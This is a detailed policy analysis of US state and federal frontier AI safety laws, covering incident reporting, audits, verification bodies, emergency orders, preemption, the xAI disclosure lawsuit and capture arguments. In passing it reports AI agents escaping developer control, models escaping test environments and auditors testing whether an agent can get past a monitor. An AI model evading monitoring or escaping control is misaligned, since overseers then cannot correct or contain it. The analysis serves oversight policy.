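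Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor, a requirement that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### How the three laws differ

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison published by the American Enterprise Institute, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and nearly all of its definition of catastrophic risk. The laws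 differ mainly in administration and enforcement.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
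| Registration and fee | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework and audit in January 2028 |

In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company therefore cannot gain time by delaying its own conclusion. New York's text is less clear because the period can start either at that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

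New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. If California's officials read that definition correctly, OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face breach to the other two states either, so the shorter deadline would not have helped.

### One report, four recipients

Lawyers describe the combined effect of these laws in opposite ways. Levi and colleagues call it an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls it "essentially a national framework". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also finds that the three states used the same template. Downey and Sepe, of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned of "a medley of compliance burdens", but they were comparing California's law with New York's as it stood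 before the 2026 amendments.

Incident reports require little duplicate work. Each state asks for the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. A company that sends the same report to California, New York and the two Illinois offices within 72 hours meets every deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, treats the 72-hour limit as a marked departure from California's law. The limit is stricter, but California does not forbid early reporting.

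One safety framework can also serve all three states, because their laws list the same ten subjects. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each, so a framework written for New York should satisfy the others. A company can also use the same quarterly summaries of risk from internal use and the same transparency report at release in all three states, provided it publishes its risk summaries in the machine-readable form that Illinois requires.

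Registration creates separate work in each state. New York and Illinois each require a list of owners, local office addresses and three contacts, and each charges developers a share of its administrative costs. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, this is a minor expense. The Illinois audit will cost far more, but a company has one set of safety practices and needs only one audit of them.

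Having to report to three states adds more penalty risk than paperwork. A large developer that reported an incident to none of the three states could owe $3 million in total for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. The three attorneys general could also disagree about what counts as "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a cautious company would have to follow the broadest interpretation. New York's office may write rules that require more from reports, such as a description of what the company did after an incident, so the three laws may become less alike over the next few years.

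Another objection is that one state's rules can affect the whole country. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, draws on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions. It argues that farmers can build special pens for the Californian market, but a developer cannot reasonably train a separate frontier model for each state. A similar piece in Lawfare adds that a state that changes how companies train a model risks changing the product for everyone.

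That argument is strong against a state law that dictates how to train a model, or against New York's original ban on risky releases. It is much weaker against the laws states have enacted, which mostly require documents. A developer must follow its safety framework, which can affect training, but the developer writes the framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed and that the ones that passed mostly reflected what companies already did.

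### Sharing reports between states

States could reduce the remaining duplication by sharing the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York do this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The idea suits New York because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator.

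New York also has the broadest legal power to share information. Its office may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", without limiting these to New York or federal bodies. California and Illinois name narrower groups of recipients. A state with no frontier AI law could learn about a dangerous incident from New York, with no added burden on the developer.

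The proposal would not by itself spare a company any filing, because Illinois requires the developer itself to send the report and would not count a copy from New York. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because New York exempts the shared reports from its own public records law but cannot exempt them from another state's. Each additional recipient also gives hackers another place to look for the reports.

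### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that year President Trump pressed for similar language in the annual defence bill. Reason (2025) describes opposition from Republicans such as Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene and Thomas Massie, who saw it as federal overreach, and from Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley.

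Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, the order claimed that state regulation would produce 50 different regimes and make compliance especially hard for start-ups. The concern about start-ups has little to do with the three frontier laws, whose heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation.

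The first detailed federal text was the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from early June 2026. Its frontier provisions closely followed the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years but let them keep enforcing consumer protection and product liability laws (American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal proposal yet for frontier safety but thought its sweeping preemption of state law made it harmful on balance.

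Seven weeks later the draft's frontier provisions became a separate bill, H.R. 9925, known as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to any company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. It would group these companies by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

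| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a public safety framework, a yearly audit, registration and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

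The spending test would cover companies that the state laws treat lightly. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue that spent $1 billion on AI over three years would have to give the federal government a safety framework, but none of the three states would require one. A company with no sales would still be exempt from the heavier duties however much it spent, because they would apply only to companies that met both the revenue and spending tests.

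A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. SB 53 sets no such minimum. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for leaving technical standards out of the statute, since those standards may soon be obsolete.

The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It also drops the death or injury requirement from two of California's categories, so theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would be reportable even if nobody got hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified, as would many of the roughly 80 other times OpenAI lost control of its agents. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company might argue that an agent it stopped within minutes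 was never out of its control.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that filed a report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If more efficient training produced dangerous models below the compute threshold, Commerce could not cover them without a new law.

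### Who checks the company's account

A company can leave damaging facts out of its own report, so Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would add professional auditors. A New York bill from May 2026 would do the same, but Smith Moses (2026), a bill-tracking site, listed it as still in committee.

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will check whether a large developer has followed its own framework and complied with the law's other rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor's report will describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Such an audit could have tested the claim that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its framework called for. But it would not show whether a framework was adequate, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

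The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of all large developers. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The IVO would cover internal use as well as released models and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not have it softened first.

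Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO estimates the benefits at $500 billion and sees a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would reject that bargain, especially if they bore the risk and others received the profits. The IVO would also have to put numbers on dangers that developers struggle to measure.

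#### Payment and lenient auditors

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The FRONTIER Act applies the same rules to its yearly audits. For independent verification organizations (IVOs), it leaves the details on conflicts of interest and funding to regulations.

These rules do not stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. An audit firm with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left over a harsh report. A rival known for gentle reports could win that client even if its fee did not depend on the result. The danger is greater in this market than in most because so few companies train frontier models.

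Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless auditor and a careful one could have the same record for years. Financial auditors face a similar temptation, but false accounts often come to light when the company runs out of money. A weak safety assessment might never be discovered unless the disaster happened.

The FRONTIER Act has several protections against lenient examiners. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to see whether another examiner reached the same findings. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. The IVO would also have to correct an earlier favourable report within seven days of concluding that the report no longer held.

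But the bill removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The bill grants this immunity because an IVO could hardly buy insurance against a disaster that costs billions of dollars. With lawsuits mostly ruled out, the threat of losing its licence would be nearly the only thing keeping an IVO careful. A stronger arrangement would have the government assign the auditor and pay it from fees on developers, so that no auditor depended on pleasing its client.

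California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would reward developers for outside review instead of requiring it. As first proposed, it would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but a certified developer would have had a defence if sued over harm from the model. This could bring companies into outside review sooner than a long fight over compulsory audits, and the private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature. But the defence would also give developers a stronger reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and a victim might then lose in court because of a poor certificate. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by protecting the independent verification organization (IVO) instead of the developer.

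#### Access and expertise

An auditor needs more than the documents a company prepares for publication. To test a claim that staff monitor every agent, the auditor would have to sample the logs, question the engineers and try to get an agent past the monitor. Illinois gives auditors access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted documents. The FRONTIER Act adds access to personnel and systems, which makes such a test possible.

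Both texts let the company restrict how auditors handle secrets. In Illinois, the company may require auditors to work on its premises and may limit their note-taking. Such limits protect model weights from theft but can make it hard for an auditor to prove a disputed finding. The FRONTIER Act would make an IVO record any material limit on its access, so officials would at least know what the IVO could not examine.

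There may not be enough qualified auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government must do it at first and gradually hand it over to private firms it has approved. The bill would require IVOs to show independence from the industry, but the people best able to assess a frontier model have often worked for its developer or a competitor. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the first suitable one received a licence, so if no organisation qualified, that duty would never begin.

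An IVO also could not stop a release. The company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond to the IVO's recommendations. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting them, though Commerce's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. If the IVO saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Emergency orders

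The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and would normally require advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait. The company could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order and decide the case within another 30 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by finding again that the danger was imminent. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

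The Secretary could halt a model, but companies would not need a license to release one. The proposal would also give developers protections that Anthropic lacked in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable and Mythos. The Secretary would have to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and notify Congress within three days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

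The protections have two gaps. First, apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, so a similar order could begin and end before any judge considered whether Commerce was right. Second, the ban on other methods applies only when officials act because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still use export controls by citing another reason, such as ordinary hacking or competition with China.

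### What the states would give up

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors intend this to displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists by name. The bill does not name them, and the word "new" could lead to a lawsuit over whether the ban covers existing duties.

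States would keep their general laws and could still regulate how people use AI. Bonta's suit against OpenAI is based on such laws, so it could probably continue. California's protections for whistleblowers might also survive, since the bill has no whistleblower rules and does not list whistleblowing among the subjects it would bar states from regulating. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

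The bill would remove some duties before replacing them. It sets no later date for preemption, so the state rules would presumably lose force as soon as it became law. Commerce would have up to 180 days to set up its incident reporting system, and companies would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. In the meantime, a developer might have no legal duty to report a serious incident to state or federal authorities.

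Smaller models would create a more lasting gap. The ban on state incident reporting covers any AI model, while the federal duty applies only to models above 10^26 operations. If a company lost control of a powerful model below that threshold, federal law would not require a report and no state could require one. The gap would widen whenever Commerce raised the threshold.

New York and Illinois already have a way to avoid duplicate reports without preemption. Each can designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own and let companies follow it instead. New York would still receive a copy of each report. Illinois would accept compliance with the federal rule in place of its whole Act, but only if the rule also required independent audits. California has a similar provision for incidents. A federal law would therefore replace most of the state paperwork if it were strict enough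 to qualify, and otherwise the state duties would remain in force.

It would not stop another state from passing a very different law, which is the best remaining argument for preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow narrow preemption only if the federal law met a set of minimum conditions. The FRONTIER Act meets some of these conditions better than any state law does, particularly on outside verification, but its effect would depend on rules that a future Under Secretary would still have to write.

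### Prospects in Congress

Congress had not enacted the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act also has competing proposals. The Great American AI Act would combine frontier rules with broader preemption of state law and measures such as workforce programmes. In the Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to release advanced systems unless they took part. That is much closer to licensing than the FRONTIER Act's ordinary reporting rules are. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and OpenAI has published a blueprint.

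In the Cato Institute article *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) reports that members of the incoming Congress want stricter AI regulation, but the president prefers lighter rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Londono sees this as an opportunity for a modest law that both sides could accept. Meanwhile, New York's duties and Illinois's registration requirement are due to begin on 1 January.

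## xAI's lawsuit: what the state may force a company to disclose

State laws on frontier AI depend on the government's power to make a company disclose what it knows about its own models. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI challenged the extent of that power in federal court, suing California Attorney General Rob Bonta to block AB 2013 three days before the law took effect. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

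AB 2013, which is separate from SB 53, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether any of it is copyrighted, personal or artificial. The law has no minimum company size and covers systems released since January 2022, even free ones (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta also used against OpenAI.

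### Trade secrets and compelled speech

xAI's property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property.

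*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that a rival that learned where xAI's data came from could get the same data. For example, most developers building a model for legal work would train it on the courts' own websites. A developer that had found a less obvious archive would have an advantage until it had to name the archive. The motion argues that publication would destroy the secret and that California offers no compensation.

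xAI has a stronger argument for its older models than for its newer ones, because it began developing AI in early 2023 and legislators did not introduce AB 2013 until January 2024. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court rejected the company's claim over pesticide data it had submitted after Congress warned that officials might disclose such data. A developer that trains a model today likewise already knows about AB 2013.

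The speech claim relies on the First Amendment, which protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. This protection can cover statements of fact. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required professional fundraisers to tell donors what share of the money reached the charity. xAI also argues that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint, because a legislative analysis said the summaries would help "identify and mitigate biases" and because the law exempts certain systems for security, aircraft and national defence. It calls the law vague, saying it cannot tell whether a summary must be "100 words or 100 pages".

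California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product and help people compare AI systems, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit supporting the state, compares the summaries to an ingredient label. A group of AI researchers told the court that keeping training data secret can hide "benchmark contamination", in which a model has trained on the questions later used to test it (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). Contamination also matters for safety rules, because a regulator can learn little about what a model can do from a contaminated score.

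The summaries that companies have published so far reveal very little. According to Popular AI, OpenAI lists broad groups such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. xAI published a similar summary as a precaution and says it contains no trade secrets. If California accepts summaries this general, xAI loses nothing of value, but consumers learn almost nothing. Requiring companies to name their sources would make the summaries more useful but would also make xAI's property claim much stronger.

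### Three standards of review

First Amendment cases often depend on how good a reason the judges require the state to give. Three standards matter here.

| Standard | When courts apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
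| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled opinions and most other compelled speech outside commerce | The rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |

*Zauderer* concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose this, reasoning that a seller has little constitutional interest in keeping accurate facts from customers.

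The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, distinguished facts from opinions in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Musk's social network had challenged a California law requiring platforms to report how they handled contested categories of content, such as hate speech and disinformation. As Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology recount, the judges accepted that a platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but they reasoned that explaining whether and how it moderated the state's chosen categories would reveal its opinions about them. The court applied strict scrutiny to those requirements and found that they probably violated the First Amendment.

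A year later the same court upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report the reasons for large price increases to a state agency. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Koh (2025), writing for a divided panel, treated the reports as commercial speech because they gave economic information about particular products on sale. The law survived intermediate scrutiny, so the panel did not decide whether the easier *Zauderer* standard applied. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, arguing that a company's explanation of its pricing strategy is not commercial speech. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a legal commentary, concludes that the Ninth Circuit now applies strict scrutiny to a duty to report to the government only if the duty requires a political or ideological statement.

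### The rulings so far

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block AB 2013 while the case continues. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model. He chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data.

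Although the judge declined to block the law, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim, because evidence might show that high-level summaries help consumers very little or that the law demands more than it needs to. On the vagueness claim, he pointed out that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he also criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI could have been more specific without making its secrets public, because courts can seal documents.

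xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, which is a fair question about a list of topics that the statute leaves open-ended. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for xAI would not settle the constitutional questions, and developers must obey AB 2013 in the meantime.

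The Supreme Court could change the standards first. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, has asked it to overturn the Oregon decision. PhRMA (2026) objects that the Ninth Circuit accepted the correction of "information asymmetries" as a sufficient reason for a reporting law. The objection has some force, because nearly every seller knows more about its product than its customers do. PhRMA also asks the Court to decide whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever claim compensation for lost trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*). In June the justices invited the federal government to give its view (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*).

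Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* argues that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It considers the speech claim the main threat, and expects a win on trade secrets or vagueness to do less damage to laws other than AB 2013. It mentions no direct challenge to SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. One could come soon, since New York's duties begin on 1 January and xAI sued over AB 2013 just days before that law's deadline.

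### The same tests applied to four duties

A requirement to file confidential incident reports is probably the one most likely to survive a court challenge. The company states what happened and when, much as a drug company tells Oregon what it charged. The state also has a stronger reason to require the report, because preventing deaths matters more than helping people choose a chatbot. The company keeps its trade secrets as long as the agency keeps the report private. However, the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's law as a rule about products on the market, and a model that a company uses only internally is not on the market. For such a model, a court would need another basis for leniency, perhaps that the report contains no political opinion.

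Confidential test results are almost as safe if the state asks for scores and findings. xAI would have trouble arguing that such results are useless, because xAI told Bernal that reports on how well models perform are far more useful to consumers than lists of data. Its own published reports cover matters such as political bias, though, and a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon is much more sensitive. A duty to publish those results in full would raise serious questions about both property and security. A duty to declare a model acceptably safe would ask for a judgement as well as facts, which is harder to defend under *X Corp.*

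A requirement to publish a data summary has a reasonable chance of surviving under either commercial-speech standard, but it is the most open to a property claim. Oregon lets companies mark information as a trade secret, and SB 53 lets them redact it, but AB 2013 has no such procedure. xAI's best precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court ruled for tobacco companies that did not want Massachusetts to publish their ingredients. The judges thought a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable secrets. Comparing the data summary to an ingredient label therefore helps California less than it first appears to.

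The requirement to publish a safety framework is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they approach catastrophic risk under headings that the state chose, and some people in the industry consider that risk speculative. A developer could argue that this resembles the law in *X Corp.*, which made platforms discuss contested subjects that the state had listed. It could also cite a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision that rejected a compelled cancer warning about the weedkiller glyphosate because reputable scientists disagreed about the danger.

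California has a good answer. The glyphosate warning put the state's words on a company's product, whereas a developer writes its own framework and may say in it that it considers the risk small. Most of the framework also describes what the company does, and such a description is closer to a platform's existing terms of service than to its political views. I think the state would probably win under intermediate scrutiny. Winning under strict scrutiny would be much harder, because the company could point out that California could have collected the same document confidentially.

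### Reports as a target for theft

Confidential filing is easier to defend in court, but the reports could be stolen, a risk that critics also saw in Biden's reporting order. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept mandatory reports from chemical plants, including the plants' assessments of their own vulnerabilities. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files, but it had to warn companies that the hackers might have seen them.

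The harm from a theft would depend on how much detail the agency had collected. A short first incident report under SB 53 would be of little use to an attacker. A test report that includes a working method of defeating a model's safeguards would be useful immediately, and so would a company's plan for protecting its weights. An agency could read such material at the company's offices and keep only its own conclusions. It could also wait for the full technical account until the company had fixed the weakness, but then officials would lack those details while the weakness could still be exploited.

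Existing laws mainly protect the reports from people who request them. California exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and whistleblower reports from its public-records law, so competitors cannot obtain them with a request. The state must also limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need them. Redaction and the anonymised annual summary protect secrets in what is published. These rules keep secrets from the public and rival firms, but the public-records exemption does not stop a hacker who gets into the agency's systems.

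Trade-secret claims also reduce what the public can learn. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, more than four per report. PhRMA put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. Koh notes that the agency had never published any of the information that companies claimed as secret. Many of the claims may be valid, but a company loses little by making one, while an agency must spend time and risk a lawsuit to reject it. AI developers would have the same incentive to redact.

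Combined figures also omit technical details that could help other developers. If California reports that three models escaped from test environments, other developers will know that escapes happen but not which software failed. The state could send them the details in confidence, but the company that reported the failure would then be helping its competitors. AB 2013 instead makes every summary public, and the companies have responded by putting very little in them.

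## Companies that ask for rules: the charge of regulatory capture

xAI went to court to avoid a disclosure law, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked legislators for stricter ones. Critics accuse them of regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Investors in start-ups say the leading developers want rules heavy enough to keep rivals out. Safety advocates say the developers want rules too weak to bind them, preferably in a federal law that overrides the states. One law could do both, by demanding costly paperwork but no real precautions, but each charge needs its own evidence.

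### Moats and weak rules

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Firms may want the state to provide subsidies, fix prices or keep out new competitors. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not let any new company into the main routes since 1938. Each protected airline gained enough from this to make lobbying for it worthwhile, while passengers individually lost too little to organise against it.

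Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the leading firm's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals'. If the market price then rises by $2, the leader makes $1 more on every unit it sells. As long as its sales don't fall, the leader gains whenever the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the leader to lose money first or its rivals to close.

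Both theories describe a moat, a rule that protects established firms from competition. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture more broadly, so that it also covers companies lobbying for weak rules or none. They count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a company's support for a good law is not capture, even if its reasons are selfish.

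*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI regulation is especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more than the officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who realise they know too little ask experts, most of whom work for the companies. A reporting duty could reduce this dependence by giving the agency its own records, though companies would still write most of them.

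### What compliance costs a small firm

The moat argument relies on much of the cost of compliance being fixed. A small company needs lawyers and a safety framework just as a large one does. If the work took ten specialists at $200,000 each, it would cost $2 million a year.

| Annual revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue | Duties under SB 53 if the company trains a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
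| $20 million | 10% | Basic transparency reports and incident reports |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | All duties |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | All duties |

Without an exemption, the smallest company would pay a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as the largest.

The $2 million is only an illustration, because there is no good public estimate of the cost of SB 53. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, estimated that AB 1018, a broader Californian bill on automated decisions, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year. That estimate was made using four language models, which is a weak method, and it covers a different bill from SB 53.

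Official methods can produce much lower figures. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes how California estimated the cost of a privacy rule using a blended rate of $56.40 an hour. At that rate, the 333 hours a year each company might have spent on Biden's reporting rule would cost less than $19,000. No frontier developer could hire suitable staff so cheaply, but even at ten times the rate, the total would be under $200,000. Audits and better security would cost much more than reports. California also assumed that privacy assessments in later years would cost only 15–30% as much as in the first. If AI reporting follows the same pattern, a new company would pay the most in its first year, when it can least afford to.

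SB 53's revenue exemption spares the $20 million company most of this cost. The law would rarely cover such a company anyway, because a training run at California's threshold cost about $70 million at 2024 prices. A company that could raise that much could probably raise another $2 million for compliance.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the $500 million test includes the revenue of affiliates. A large company therefore can't escape the heavier duties by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary.

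The companies most exposed in California are those just above the revenue threshold, and 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to ruin them. Smaller developers are more exposed in Europe, where the systemic-risk duties have no revenue exemption. A European laboratory with $20 million in revenue could face the full 10%.

### Asking for licences, then opposing them

The best-known request for regulation came from Sam Altman, who told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Stigler would have seen this as a barrier to entry, but Altman also said the rules should not hold back small companies and open-source projects.

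OpenAI's other lobbying does not fit the moat theory well. In 2022 it sent European officials a white paper on the AI Act. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites the white paper as an example of capture because it urged a narrow interpretation of the rules for general-purpose systems. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

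The fight over SB 1047 is stronger evidence against the theory that large developers want costly laws to keep out rivals. If the theory were right, they should have supported this bill, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules instead of a state. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Governor Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

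In December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an account of this lobbying on X, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in Chinese. Amodei says that every large company intensely disliked the bill, and that an investor made a mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose it outright. He had also read public choice economics, the field that studies how interest groups shape policy, to see whether the charge of capture had merit. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes almost no sense. Amodei is hardly neutral, but the companies' public positions on SB 1047 support his claim that they disliked the bill.

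OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a federal testing agreement. Anthropic endorsed the bill the next month, saying the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches.

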